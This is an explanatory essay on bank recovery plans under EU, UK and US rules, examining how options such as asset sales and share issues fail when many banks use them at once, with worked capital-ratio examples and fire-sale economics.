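# Whether recovery options work when many firms need them at once: banks and AI developers

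## What a recovery plan lists, and what changes in a common shock

A bank's recovery plan sets out how the bank would restore its finances after a severe loss while its own managers still run it. The plan lists individual measures, called recovery options, such as issuing shares, selling loans or selling a subsidiary. Banks in the European Union and the United Kingdom must keep such plans, and supervisors review them.

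Suppose a bank loses heavily on its loans to companies and needs capital. It owns an asset management business, which invests other people's savings for a fee, and an insurer has wanted to buy that business for years. The bank sells it, books a profit and carries on lending. Now suppose ten similar banks suffer the same loss, and all try to sell their asset management businesses to that insurer in the same month. The insurer buys one, probably for less than it would have paid a year earlier, and the other nine banks still need capital, even though each bank's recovery plan was accurate about that bank.

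The same question arises for AI developers, because their safeguards use similar techniques and one flaw could defeat several of them at once. A developer's fallback options, such as withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier one, may work differently when its competitors need theirs in the same week.

### Why regulators asked for plans

Banks had contingency plans before the financial crisis of 2007–09, but the plans were poor. Toronto Centre's *Recovery Planning* (2020), a guidance note from an organisation that trains financial supervisors, lists the faults. Banks often planned separately for shortages of capital, shortages of cash and operational breakdowns. Boards did not discuss the plans, and the shocks they covered were too mild. Many banks prepared only for idiosyncratic stress, meaning trouble at their own bank while the others carried on as normal. Many of those that did plan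 for a market-wide shock assumed a "flight to quality", in which nervous investors and depositors would move their money to them. Some banks do attract money this way, but they cannot all draw it from one another.

When the crisis came, banks were slow to strengthen themselves. Sellar and Adeleye (2016), in *Recovery planning*, an article for the Bank of England, say this was partly because banks had not worked out what they would do or done the groundwork for it. This lack of preparation made it harder to cope with a second problem, that many banks held too little capital to begin with.

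The British regulator first required recovery plans in 2011. That October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, adopted an international standard, and the G20 leaders endorsed it a month later. The expanded edition of that standard, the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014), calls for credible options for both stress confined to one firm and market-wide stress. The EU wrote recovery planning into law in *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014). The large banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly must now submit their plans every year, according to the ECB's *Recovery plans*.

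The United States, by contrast, has withdrawn its recovery planning guidelines for banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidelines in 2016, extended them to more banks in 2024, and withdrew them in a final rule (OCC, 2026). It estimated that they took each of 21 banks about 32,000 hours of work, and it called much of the resulting paperwork "scenario-dependent or otherwise conjectural" and so of little use in a real emergency. Several commenters argued that the bank failures of 2023 were a reason to keep or tighten the guidelines, and two complained that the agency had produced too little data. The OCC answered that it relied on its supervisors' observations and expert judgement. That is weak support for withdrawing the guidelines, but the objection about scenarios is reasonable, because the price a bank can get for a subsidiary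 depends on the circumstances of the sale. The OCC still expects every bank to have a contingency funding plan, which covers shortages of cash.

### Recovery and resolution

If recovery does not work, a public authority handles the failing bank in a process called resolution. In Britain, that authority is the Bank of England. Under the FSB standard, resolution should begin when a bank is no longer viable, or soon will not be, and has no reasonable prospect of becoming viable again. Ideally, the authority steps in before losses have consumed all the shareholders' money. The bank's management writes and carries out the recovery plan, while the authority writes and carries out the resolution plan.

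In a common shock, the most important difference between recovery and resolution is that recovery depends on other people's consent. A resolution authority can dismiss the directors, override the shareholders, turn debt into shares and transfer parts of the business without asking creditors. A bank in recovery has none of these powers and must find people who will agree to buy, lend or invest, often when they know it is in trouble.

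### Capital and liquidity on a small balance sheet

Recovery options have to repair a bank's capital and its liquidity. Capital is the bank's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses. Liquidity is the ability to make payments when they are due. A bank can have enough of one and run out of the other.

An imaginary bank has assets of £100 billion: 20 in cash and government bonds, 40 in mortgages, 38 in loans to companies and 2 in its asset management arm. It owes 94 to depositors and other lenders, which leaves 6 of capital. In this example, all of the capital is Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), the kind that absorbs losses best, which consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits.

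A government bond is less likely to lose value than a company loan, so the CET1 ratio weights each asset by its risk. The ratio is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. With illustrative weights of zero for cash and government bonds, 50 per cent for mortgages and 100 per cent for the rest, the bank has risk-weighted assets of 20 + 38 + 2 = 60. Its capital is 6, so its CET1 ratio is 6/60, or 10 per cent.

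The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) divides a bank's easily sold assets by the cash outflows it would expect over 30 days of stress. If this bank expects outflows of 16, its LCR is 20/16, or 125 per cent.

Now the bank loses 2 on its company loans and looks for a buyer for the asset management arm.

| | CET1 capital | Risk-weighted assets | CET1 ratio | Easily sold assets | LCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
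| Before the loss | 6 | 60 | 10.0% | 20 | 125% |
| After the loss | 4 | 58 | 6.9% | 20 | 125% |
| Arm sold for 4 | 6 | 56 | 10.7% | 24 | 150% |
| Arm sold for 1 | 3 | 56 | 5.4% | 21 | 131% |

The sale repairs the damage at a price of 4, but at a price of 1 it leaves the bank with more cash and less capital than if it had not sold. More generally, Sellar and Adeleye write that selling at a loss brings in cash but weakens the capital position if the loss outweighs the fall in risk-weighted assets.

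A sale raises the CET1 ratio only if the loss on it, as a share of book value, is smaller than w × C/R, where w is the asset's risk weight, C is capital and R is risk-weighted assets. For this bank after its loss, C/R is 6.9 per cent, so a company loan with a weight of 100 per cent must fetch more than about 93 per cent of its book value, and a mortgage more than about 96.5 per cent. A modest fall in prices is therefore enough to make a sale lower the ratio.

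### The options, and who has to agree

The fullest public catalogue of recovery options comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules. Its *Recovery Planning Comparative Report on Recovery Options* (2017) compares the plans of 23 cross-border banking groups, which list between 8 and 56 options each. The report also describes the obstacles that the banks foresaw, many of which amount to a refusal by someone outside the bank.

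Capital raising usually means issuing new shares. If the invented bank raises 2 after its loss, its CET1 ratio rises from 6.9 to 10.3 per cent. Existing shareholders may have to authorise the issue. Underwriters, the firms that promise to take up any unsold shares, want to examine the accounts first, and then investors have to be willing to buy the shares. A bank can also offer holders of its other capital instruments shares in exchange, but they have to accept.

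To sell a portfolio of assets, such as a block of mortgages, a bank needs a buyer with cash. Some loan contracts restrict transfers, for instance on data protection grounds. The bank may instead securitise the loans by packaging them, or the risk on them, into securities for investors. Rating agencies then influence the deal, and the supervisor must sometimes confirm that the bank has actually transferred the risk.

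Disposals, the sale of a subsidiary or a whole line of business, need the consent of the most parties. The buyer must be willing and able to finance the purchase. Competition authorities may object to the buyer, and regulators in each country concerned may have to approve the new owner and managers. Joint-venture partners may hold rights to buy or sell when control changes, and unions or works councils may have to be included in the negotiation. Shared computer systems may also make the subsidiary hard to separate from the rest of the group. Sellar and Adeleye add that a bank which sells a major source of its profits may survive in the short term but have no sustainable business afterwards.

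A bank can reduce its risk mostly on its own, by letting loans mature without making new ones or by closing trading positions. If the invented bank has company loans worth 10 repaid in full at maturity and doesn't replace them, its risk-weighted assets fall from 58 to 48 and its CET1 ratio rises to 8.3 per cent without new capital. But trading partners have to agree to end contracts early, and a borrower with a committed credit line can insist on drawing it.

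Cost cuts include lower bonuses, fewer staff and postponed computer projects. Employees' representatives and suppliers with long contracts can delay these cuts, and severance payments come before the savings. The savings tend to be small compared with a severe loss. For example, a saving of 0.2 takes the invented bank from 6.9 to 7.2 per cent.

A bank retains earnings by cancelling its dividend, or by skipping interest on certain bonds that count as capital. This requires little outside agreement, but it works only if the bank has earnings to retain, and bondholders may sue. One option in the plan can also weaken another, even at a single bank. The EBA recorded that investors who have lost their dividend may be less keen to buy shares when the bank next issues them.

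Wholesale funding is borrowing from professional lenders, through money markets or bond issues. It supplies cash but leaves capital unchanged. Lenders decide whether to provide it and at what rate, and a rating downgrade can discourage them.

Central bank facilities also supply only cash. The bank hands over collateral and borrows the collateral's value less a haircut, a deduction for the risk that the collateral loses value. The central bank chooses which collateral to accept and how large the haircut is, and can change both. The Toronto Centre's view is that a recovery plan should count only on arrangements the central bank has announced in advance, and not on any government support. EU law has a separate term, emergency liquidity assistance, for central bank money provided outside normal monetary policy to a solvent institution with temporary liquidity problems. The EBA's list shows that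 some banks had still included emergency facilities among their options.

### Common cause and crowding

System-wide stress can make these options fail in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is common cause, where the shock itself closes the market. If share prices have collapsed and investors are hoarding cash, a bank cannot issue shares even if no other bank tries to. In Sellar and Adeleye's example, a bank that has suffered a large operational loss of its own can fairly assume it will still be able to sell bonds, but that assumption is much weaker in a market-wide stress.

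The other is crowding, where the option would have worked in the same shock if only one bank had used it, but the market cannot serve them all. If the insurer in the opening example has lost so much on its own investments that it can buy nothing, the first bank's sale would have failed even if the other nine had stayed away, so the failure has a common cause. If the insurer is healthy and has money for one purchase at the full price of 4, any one bank could have sold to it alone, so the failure is due to crowding. The ten plans each list a capital gain of 2, or 20 in all, but the banks together receive only 2.

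In a real crisis the two mix. Hurried sales push prices down, and lower prices weaken the firms that might have bought. Economists study this process in models of fire sales. Crowding can do harm even if the buyers remain. On the arithmetic above, if prices fell by 7 per cent, selling company loans would leave the invented bank worse off than not selling them.

A bank can estimate common-cause damage by itself, by writing a scenario with falling prices and closed bond markets and applying a haircut to each option. To estimate crowding, it would have to know what other banks intend to do, and only the supervisor sees their plans. Sellar and Adeleye describe how Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority can add up the shares that all banks propose to issue in a market-wide stress, compare the total with what banks raised in the financial crisis, and ask who would buy. It passes on any concerns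 to groups of similar banks in general terms, so that none of them can identify another. In its guidance, the FSB likewise asks authorities to consider what happens if several firms take the same measures at once.

A longer list of options protects a bank against a common cause if the options depend on different markets. It helps against crowding only if other banks' lists are different, and the 23 plans that the EBA compared were broadly similar. Of these, 22 included the sale of a subsidiary and 22 included raising capital by public offer. But options of the same type may not depend on the same buyers. A leasing company in one country and a fund manager in another may attract quite different bidders, whereas two large share issues in the same month are likely to go to many of the same investors.

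## How the rules test options, and where other banks enter

Directive 2014/59/EU, which introduced recovery plans across the EU, gives supervisors six months to review each bank's plan. Under Article 6(2)(b), they must judge whether the bank could probably carry out its recovery options quickly and effectively under stress, with as little harm to the financial system as possible, including in a crisis that would lead other banks to use their own plans at about the same time.

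An option can satisfy one half of this test and fail the other. A bank that quickly sells a large block of bonds may get its cash but push down the value of the same bonds at every other bank. If a bank instead waits for a buyer who has already spent the money elsewhere, it harms nobody but gets no cash.

Delegated Regulation 2016/1075, which contains the European Commission's detailed rules under the directive, lists the points a supervisor reviews when applying the test. Under Article 19(3), the range of options should be wide enough to reduce the risk that other banks' recovery actions interfere with them. Under Article 19(4), the supervisor considers how far the options conflict with those of banks that have similar weaknesses, for example because they are in the same line of business. Under Article 19(5), the supervisor considers how far an option would become less effective or less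 feasible if several banks used it at once. These three paragraphs deal with crowding. Common-cause damage falls mainly under Article 19(1), which covers whether the options would work in severe economic or financial stress.

Under Article 10, the bank must also state the assumptions behind the estimated benefit of each option, including any about how other financial institutions will behave. A bank that expects to be the only seller therefore has to say so in its plan. The supervisor then judges whether the assumptions are realistic.

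None of these provisions includes a formula for calculating the damage or a limit on how much is acceptable. The supervisor's criteria come from the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on the Assessment of Recovery Plans* (2014), which left out metrics and relied on supervisors' professional judgement.

### The complaint that banks cannot see rival plans

When the EBA consulted on those criteria in 2013, several respondents objected that a bank could not take its competitors' plans into account because it could not see them. One asked who would assess conflicts between plans, whether the supervisor would tell the banks about them, and whether the banks could then improve their plans. Two wanted the authorities, and the EBA in particular, to work out what would happen if many banks took similar measures at once, and to give banks the results. Another proposed that supervisors should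 judge the plausibility of options only for scenarios in which a single bank is in trouble.

The EBA replied that supervisors were responsible for assessing the conflicts, but that banks should be aware of them when planning. It agreed that a supervisor should not automatically reject an option because other banks also list it. It would not drop system-wide events, which the directive requires plans to cover. Some wanted a calculation for the whole system, but the EBA offered only to keep promoting common methods and the sharing of experience among supervisors.

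The banks were right about access, and supervisors have a milder form of the same problem. Under the directive, a banking group's plan goes to the authorities responsible for that group's subsidiaries, significant branches and resolution, but not to the supervisors of unrelated competitors. If banks in two countries both count on selling to the same insurer, each supervisor may see only one of the two plans. The ECB is better placed because it receives the plans of all the large banks it supervises directly.

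### Adding up one bank's options

A supervisor also needs to know a bank's overall recovery capacity (ORC), which is the total improvement in capital or liquidity from the options the bank could use. The EBA surveyed supervisors and found that banks calculated ORC in many ways and that some left it out, so it issued guidelines in July 2023. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2024), adopted them in a circular that includes their full text, the EBA's answers to critics and a worked example.

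The bank begins with a list of credible and feasible options, each assessed on its own, and a set of severe scenarios. A scenario is severe enough if the bank would fall below its minimum capital or liquidity requirements without acting. The EBA allows rare exceptions for capital but none for liquidity, because a bank can lose its cash extremely fast.

The calculation has four steps. The bank first selects the options it could use in a given scenario and drops any with little chance of success. For example, a bank may sensibly include a share issue in its plan but drop it in a scenario where investors have stopped buying bank shares.

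Next, the bank adjusts its selection for what the EBA calls constraining factors, which arise when it uses several options together or in sequence. Paragraph 29 of the guidelines lists five:

- Some options exclude each other. A bank cannot securitise a loan portfolio that it has already sold.
- One option may weaken another, as when a bank limits its dividend and then tries to issue shares.
- The bank may have too few specialists to prepare several securitisations at once.
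- A burst of emergency measures may damage the bank's reputation in the market.
- Measures that do little harm separately may together spoil the bank's business model or its profits.

In the third step, the bank adds up the gains, allowing for how each option affects the next. The imaginary bank in the previous section had capital of 4 and risk-weighted assets of 58 after its loss. If it issues shares worth 2 straight away, its CET1 ratio rises by 3.4 percentage points. If it first lets company loans worth 10 mature, which cuts its risk-weighted assets to 48, the same share issue adds 4.2 points.

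The bank counts capital gains that arrive within 18 months and liquidity gains that arrive within six. Both periods start when the bank breaches one of the indicators in its plan, the warning levels that prompt its managers to consider acting. The draft guidelines allowed only 12 months for capital, but the EBA extended the period because disposals can take longer. The extension is fair to a bank selling alone, but in a common shock it lets every bank count more disposals without adding any buyers. Existing buyers do, however, have longer to find the money.

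In the last step, the bank states its ORC as a range, from the smallest total gain in any scenario to the largest. It gives separate ranges for capital and liquidity, and leaves out of each any scenario that does not reduce the ratio in question.

### The example of Institution XYZ

The EBA illustrates the method with a fictional medium-sized bank, Institution XYZ, which has eight recovery options. Four need private buyers or investors: issuing shares, selling a subsidiary, selling loans and equity stakes, and renegotiating or buying back the bank's own debt. The other four are lending less, skipping bonuses, cancelling the dividend and borrowing from the central bank.

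XYZ tests these options in three scenarios. The gains in its CET1 ratio are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| Scenario | Gain in CET1 ratio | Gain in LCR |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide, slow-moving | 450 basis points | not relevant |
| Idiosyncratic, fast-moving | not relevant | 70 percentage points |
| Both combined | 360 basis points | 40 percentage points |
| ORC | 360–450 basis points | 40–70 percentage points |

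Both capital figures assume a system-wide crisis, and the lower one adds problems specific to XYZ, so the difference of 90 basis points doesn't measure the effect of a system-wide crisis. To measure crowding, XYZ would have to calculate its gain twice for the same shock, once with its competitors using their recovery options and once without. The example doesn't include this calculation. XYZ examines only interactions between its own options, such as whether lending less would interfere with a deal over its debt.

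The omission could change the score the supervisor gives. Under the guidelines, the supervisor checks what the bank's ratios would be with its ORC included, corrected if necessary. The score is "satisfactory" if the ratios end above the bank's own indicators. It is "adequate with potential room for improvement" if they fall short of the indicators but still cover the minimum requirements and the buffers, which are extra capital on top of the minimum. Otherwise the score is "weak".

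The EBA gives XYZ a minimum CET1 ratio of 6 per cent. Suppose buffers raise this to 8.5 per cent, the bank's indicator is at 9 per cent, and either capital scenario would reduce the ratio to 5.5 per cent if the bank did nothing. These three figures and the losses from crowding in the last two rows of the table are invented.

| Scenario | Gain in CET1 ratio | CET1 ratio afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
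| System-wide | 4.5 points | 10.0% | Satisfactory |
| Combined | 3.6 points | 9.1% | Satisfactory |
| Combined, 0.5 points lost to crowding | 3.1 points | 8.6% | Adequate |
| Combined, 1 point lost to crowding | 2.6 points | 8.1% | Weak |

On these figures, XYZ goes from the best score to the worst if crowding cuts its expected gain from 3.6 points to 2.6, which is also well below the range of 3.6 to 4.5 it reports. The bottom of an ORC range is the worst result among the scenarios the bank wrote, so a bank that ignores its competitors in all of them can gain less than the bottom of its range.

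### Where other banks enter the calculation

The five constraining factors all concern the bank's own options. Other banks come into the guidelines elsewhere, mostly indirectly. When a bank decides whether an option is credible, it has to consider how carrying it out would affect the financial system. The EBA explains that an option may lack credibility if it would threaten financial stability. This test doesn't cover the harm that other banks' actions could do to the bank. A bank could comply by concluding that its share issue is too small to disturb the market, without asking whether its competitors' share issues would leave any investors for its own.

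The guidelines also mention that disposals and fundraising depend on third parties, and they require a bank to consider whether a scenario is system-wide when it estimates how long an option would take. A careful bank could allow for crowding here by assuming fewer buyers and slower sales, but the four steps don't require it to estimate how many other sellers there would be.

The supervisor then reviews the bank's figure and can remove an option from the total, lengthen its timetable or reduce its estimated benefit. The result is the adjusted ORC, which cannot exceed the bank's own figure. To help decide on adjustments, the supervisor can compare the bank with similar banks on the options they list, the gains and timetables they expect, and the obstacles they foresee.

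Such a comparison is good at finding a bank whose estimates are out of line, but crowding can occur even when all the estimates agree. If ten banks each expect to sell a fund manager to the same insurer within nine months at the full price, each estimate looks normal beside the other nine. The supervisor has to add the plans together to see the conflict. Article 19(5) requires it to consider the effect of simultaneous use, and the guidelines allow a haircut for this reason, since a bank in a system-wide crisis cannot realistically expect to be the only seller. But the guidelines don't include a step for adding up different banks' plans.

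It is also unclear whose plan the supervisor should correct. If the insurer can make only one purchase, which brings a capital gain of 2, an even split would credit each of the ten banks with 0.2, which none of them would receive. A cautious supervisor could count the sale at full value when only one bank is in trouble and at zero in a system-wide scenario. This would be too harsh on whichever bank sold first, but it would avoid relying on a gain that nine of the ten will not get. The EBA's method could allow for this, because it already calculates the gain separately for each scenario.

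If a supervisor finds a material deficiency in a plan, the bank has two months to submit a revised plan, or three if the supervisor agrees. If the revised plan also falls short, the supervisor can demand specific changes. As a last resort, it can order the bank to change its business, for instance by taking less risk or funding itself differently. These powers apply to one bank at a time. If ten banks submitted plans that were each sound alone but incompatible with one another, the supervisor would still have to decide which ones to call deficient.

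Some banks do not have to calculate their ORC. The directive allows simpler plans for banks whose failure would be unlikely to do serious damage, and the CSSF does not apply the ORC guidelines to Luxembourg banks with such plans. This saves work at banks that matter little individually, but they may matter more as a group, because small banks in the same business could all need the same buyers.

### The dispute over haircuts and peer comparison

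The EBA received nine responses to its draft ORC guidelines in early 2023, and many of the complaints concerned the supervisor's role in the calculation. Respondents argued that every option in a plan should count as feasible, and that haircuts would reflect only the supervisor's subjective view. They also considered peer comparison inappropriate, because each recovery plan is specific to its bank.

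The EBA left the text unchanged. In its reply, which the CSSF reprints, it pointed out that the law already requires supervisors to check whether a plan contains enough plausible and viable options. It wrote that the guidelines set no fixed or automatic haircuts, but that a supervisor could apply a haircut if the bank's assumptions or figures were unrealistic. It described peer comparison as only a tool supervisors could use.

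The claim that every listed option should count as feasible is hard to accept, because the bank itself decides what to list. The complaint about subjectivity is stronger, particularly for crowding. If a supervisor thinks a sale would take longer than the bank expects, the two can argue about the evidence. But a haircut for crowding would depend on competitors' confidential plans, which the bank cannot check. The EBA expects supervisors to explain their assessments, but a full explanation here would disclose another bank's plan. Britain avoids this by describing such concerns to groups of banks in general terms, though that gives each bank less to act on.

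The guidelines require a bank to consider how an option has worked in the past, for itself or for similar banks. The European Federation of Building Societies objected in its *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines on the overall recovery capacity* that a search for other banks' experience would take a long time and find little. It said that banks in trouble typically tell their supervisors but not the public, because publicity could make the trouble worse. The objection is persuasive for problems that small banks fix privately, but much less so for share issues and sales of large subsidiaries, which usually become public. The EBA kept the requirement, which applies only where information is available.

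The federation also wanted to shorten the list of constraining factors, arguing that mutually exclusive options and staff shortages were both cases of one option affecting another. The shorter list might have been tidier, but it would still have covered only interactions within a single bank.

Many respondents complained that the scenarios were too severe. They argued that a bank that had fallen to its minimum capital requirement was closer to resolution than to recovery, and that a well-capitalised bank would have to assume an implausible disaster to reach that level. The EBA answered that only a scenario close to failure would test all of a bank's options, and that the bank would reach the minimum only if it took no action.

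This argument also matters for crowding, because a system-wide shock large enough to exhaust a strong bank's capital would probably have driven weaker banks to use their own options first. The strong bank would then approach the obvious buyers after the others had. The guidelines specify how far the bank's own ratios must fall, but not how many other banks are in trouble at the time, so a scenario can be very severe for the bank and still understate the competition it would face for buyers.

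### What a bank can do without seeing other plans

A bank can still make a rough estimate without seeing its competitors' plans. It knows their business models and can assume that their plans resemble its own, which is a reasonable starting point given how similar the plans in the EBA's 2017 comparison were. If a bank plans to raise €2 billion and has nine competitors of similar size, it can assume that the ten banks together will seek €20 billion. It can then compare that amount with what investors have bought from banks in past crises.

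For disposals, the bank can count the likely buyers and identify those its competitors would also approach. A buyer from outside the financial sector, or one with a particular reason to want that subsidiary, may be more dependable than an insurer on every bank's list. The bank can also give less weight to buyers that the same shock would hurt.

A bank can test its margin for error without information about other banks. In the invented figures for XYZ, the combined scenario leaves the CET1 ratio at 9.1 per cent, which is 0.6 points above the minimum requirement and buffers. XYZ can therefore lose one sixth of its expected gain of 3.6 points before its score becomes weak. If the options that need outside buyers or investors supply more than one sixth of the total gain, their complete failure would make the score weak.

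But a bank cannot use these methods to find out whether a competitor is already counting on the same buyer, how much that competitor intends to sell or how soon it would act. Only an authority that has several banks' plans could find out. The respondents who asked in 2013 for the results of such an exercise made a sensible request. For example, an authority could publish the total amount of shares that a group of banks plans to issue without revealing how much any one bank plans to issue, provided the group was large enough.

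### Britain, the United States and the EU's simplification plans

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets out what it expects of recovery plans in supervisory statement SS9/17. Sellar and Adeleye described in 2016 how the PRA adds up the share issues in different banks' plans, a step that the EBA's method lacks.

The PRA's *PS10/26* (2026), published on 26 March, made the latest revision to SS9/17. It covers the threshold for resolution assessments and how often banks review their recovery plans, but not crowding. Small domestic deposit takers, a category of smaller British banks and building societies, must now review their plans at least every two years instead of every year. The change took effect on 1 April, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA policy statement on amendments to resolution assessment threshold*. The PRA still advises these banks to update sooner after any important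 change, and it expects new and growing banks to update more often. Even so, any total that includes small banks' plans may now rest on older figures.

The American guidelines were narrower than the EU rules even before the OCC withdrew them. According to the OCC's final rule in the Federal Register (2026), a bank was supposed to have indicators of severe stress, a wide range of credible options and an assessment of how those options would affect the bank itself. The final rule describes no counterpart to the EU's review of simultaneous use. The guidelines first applied to banks with at least $50 billion of assets. The OCC raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 and lowered it to $100 billion in 2024, when it also added a requirement to test the plans.

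The withdrawal took effect on 1 May 2026. Banks may continue to write recovery plans, but the OCC will no longer examine them. The OCC argued that a bank's managers are best placed to assess the risks unique to their institution. That argument is plausible for a bank's own loans and staff, but weaker for crowding, which depends on competitors' intentions that the managers cannot see. A supervisor that does not examine recovery plans also cannot readily add them together.

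The EU is also simplifying its banking rules, but the main proposals of 2026 don't cover the criteria for recovery plans. In January, the EBA revised its standards for resolution plans and for the groups of authorities that cooperate on resolution, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA updates RTS to streamline resolution planning and strengthen cooperation* (2026). Those standards were originally part of the same delegated regulation as Article 19, but the recovery plan criteria are separate. A wider review could cover those criteria later. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA launches consultation on simplifying the credit risk framework* (2026) reports that a 2025 EBA report recommended reviewing all the agency's technical standards and guidelines for the EU's common banking rulebook, starting with credit risk.

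In July 2026, the EU presented a broader banking reform that aims to lift national barriers and unlock investment (Euronews, *EU unveils banking reforms to unlock billions in investment*, 2026). If lower barriers bring in more foreign bidders, banks could find it easier to sell their subsidiaries in a crisis confined to one country. Lower barriers would help less in a crisis that also affects the foreign bidders.

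The EBA proposed in June to simplify how capital buffers and other requirements fit together. This could affect recovery plans even if the ORC guidelines stay the same, because a bank's score depends on whether it can get back above its minimum requirements and buffers. If the EU lowered some of those buffers, a bank could move from "weak" to "adequate" even though its options and the number of competitors trying to use them hadn't changed.

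## What economic theory predicts when many banks sell or raise capital

The EU rules require supervisors to consider what happens when several banks use the same option at once, but give no method for calculating the damage. Economists have worked on that problem since the early 1990s. Most of their models describe fire sales, in which sellers in a hurry accept much less than a patient owner would. Issuing shares is difficult for other reasons, which involve what investors don't know about a bank and who gains when it receives new capital.

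### Buyers who are short of money at the same time

The best buyer of a specialised asset is usually another firm in the same industry, because it knows what the asset is worth and how to use it. Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, pointed out that this buyer is likely to be in financial trouble at the same time as the seller. The asset then sells for less than it is worth in its best use.

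Bank loans are specialised in this sense. A bank that lends to small manufacturers has staff who understand the borrowers and can collect from those that fall behind. A pension fund could own the same loans, but it would have to pay somebody to manage them, and it may suspect the seller of getting rid of the worst ones. If a recession has hit every bank that lends to manufacturers, the pension fund may be the only bidder left.

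The discount is larger when firms in an industry have borrowed more, because more of them need to sell in a downturn and fewer can afford to buy, as *Asset Redeployability, Liquidation Value, and Endogenous Capital Structure Heterogeneity* (Bernardo and colleagues, 2021) explains. The price a firm can expect therefore depends partly on its competitors' debts.

In Allen and Gale's *Liquidity, asset prices and systemic risk*, an asset's price reflects the returns buyers expect from it when they hold plenty of cash. When they hold little, the price depends on how much cash they have, which economists call cash-in-the-market pricing. In the simplest case, the price is the buyers' total cash divided by the quantity on sale. A loan can then sell for less than everyone in the market thinks it is worth, because nobody has the money to bid more.

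### When a loan sale raises the capital ratio

Suppose a bank has capital C and risk-weighted assets R. It sells assets with a book value of S and a risk weight of w, and loses d on every euro sold. Its capital falls to C − dS and its risk-weighted assets fall to R − wS. The CET1 ratio rises if

(C − dS) / (R − wS) > C / R

Multiplying out and cancelling the common terms leaves the limit from the first section:

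d < w × C/R

The size of the sale drops out, so it matters only if it moves the price.

The limit is strictest for the banks that most need to sell, because the lower a bank's capital ratio, the smaller the discount at which a sale still raises it. If a bank sells government bonds with a risk weight of zero at any loss, its ratio falls.

Braouezec and Wagalath, in *Risk-based capital requirements and optimal liquidation in a stress scenario*, find that in a perfectly competitive market a bank should sell the assets with the highest risk weights first. If every bank does this, they all start by selling the same kinds of assets. Braouezec and Wagalath also find that when a bank can sell its loans only at a discount, each sale may lower its capital ratio further. They call this a "death spiral".

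Suppose ten identical banks each have capital of 8 and risk-weighted assets of 100. Each plans to sell company loans with a book value of 10 and a risk weight of 100 per cent. Buyers would pay at most 95 per cent of book value, and together they have 80 in cash.

| Sales | Price | Capital of each seller | Risk-weighted assets | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.00 | 100.0 | 8.00% |
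| One bank sells 10 | 95 | 7.50 | 90.0 | 8.33% |
| Ten banks sell 8.4 each | 95 | 7.58 | 91.6 | 8.28% |
| Ten banks sell 10 each | 80 | 6.00 | 90.0 | 6.67% |

At a capital ratio of 8 per cent, a bank can lose up to 8 cents per euro on the loans it sells without lowering its ratio, so the break-even price is 92. If one bank sells alone, its ratio rises by a third of a percentage point. If all ten sell, they offer loans worth 100 to buyers with 80 in cash, and each bank's ratio ends up 1.33 percentage points lower than if it had done nothing. A bank that expects this will not sell, so the option is of no use to it, even though it looked sound in its plan.

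If the ten banks coordinated to sell 84 between them instead of 100, the buyers could pay the full 95 and every bank would gain. Alternatively, eight banks could sell everything they planned to if the other two sold nothing. Without coordination, each bank has a reason to sell before the others do, perhaps before it needs to.

Refusing to sell protects a bank only if it doesn't have to value the assets it keeps at the market price. Banks usually recognise losses slowly on loans they plan to hold to maturity, but they must write down many of their bonds as soon as prices fall. Suppose the assets in the example are such bonds, owned by a hundred small banks instead of ten larger ones. If all the banks sell and the price falls to 80, each again ends up at 6.67 per cent. If one bank refuses to sell, it must write down its bonds by almost as much and still carries their risk weight, so it ends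 up at about 6.2 per cent. Each bank therefore does better by selling if the others sell, although all of them would have stayed at 8 per cent if none had sold. *Emergence of Homophily under Contextual Mechanisms* (2025) contains a similar result for banks that sell to meet a limit on their borrowing.

*Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices* (Banerjee and Feinstein, 2019) describes another reason to sell. If sales push a price down steadily from 100 to 80, the sellers receive 90 on average, but anyone who still owns the asset has to value it at 80.

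A recovery plan can therefore go wrong in two ways. If the bank holds loans at book value, it may find the option useless and not use it. If it holds bonds at market value, it may use the option and lower the capital of every other bank that owns the same bonds.

### How one bank's sales reach the others

Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2011), in *Vulnerable Banks*, turned this mechanism into a model that supervisors can apply to published balance sheets. A journal published the final version in 2015. The model has four steps:

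1. Bank n has assets aₙ and a debt-to-equity ratio bₙ, and it loses a fraction rₙ of its assets. To get back to its old ratio, it sells assets worth aₙbₙrₙ. For example, a bank with assets of 100, debt of 90 and equity of 10 loses 1. Its equity falls to 9, which supports debt of only 81, so it sells assets worth 9 and repays debt.
2. The bank sells a slice of everything it owns. If asset k makes up a share mₙₖ of its portfolio, then all banks together sell Sₖ = Σₙ mₙₖaₙbₙrₙ of that asset.
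3. The price of asset k falls by lₖSₖ, where lₖ is the fall per euro sold.
4. Every bank that owns the asset writes it down. If banks together own Hₖ of asset k and have total equity E, the sales cost them a fraction AV = (1/E) Σₖ HₖlₖSₖ of their equity. The economists call this aggregate vulnerability.

AV leaves out the original loss, so it measures only the damage from selling. It is high if large, indebted banks take big losses and own hard-to-sell assets that other banks also own.

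The model also separates the harm a bank does from the harm it suffers. A small, heavily indebted bank may be very exposed to other banks' sales while selling too little to hurt anyone else. EU supervisors have to judge both kinds of harm when they review a plan, and a good result on one is only weak evidence of a good result on the other.

Splitting a large bank into ten small ones with the same assets and debt ratio leaves AV unchanged, because together they sell as much as the large bank would. This is a reason for caution about the simpler plans that EU law allows for small banks.

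Greenwood and his co-authors applied the model to 90 European banks, using data from the EBA's 2011 stress test. They supposed that the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain lost half their value. The direct loss came to €381 billion, or about 40 per cent of the banks' equity. The sales that followed added losses equal to another 245 per cent of equity.

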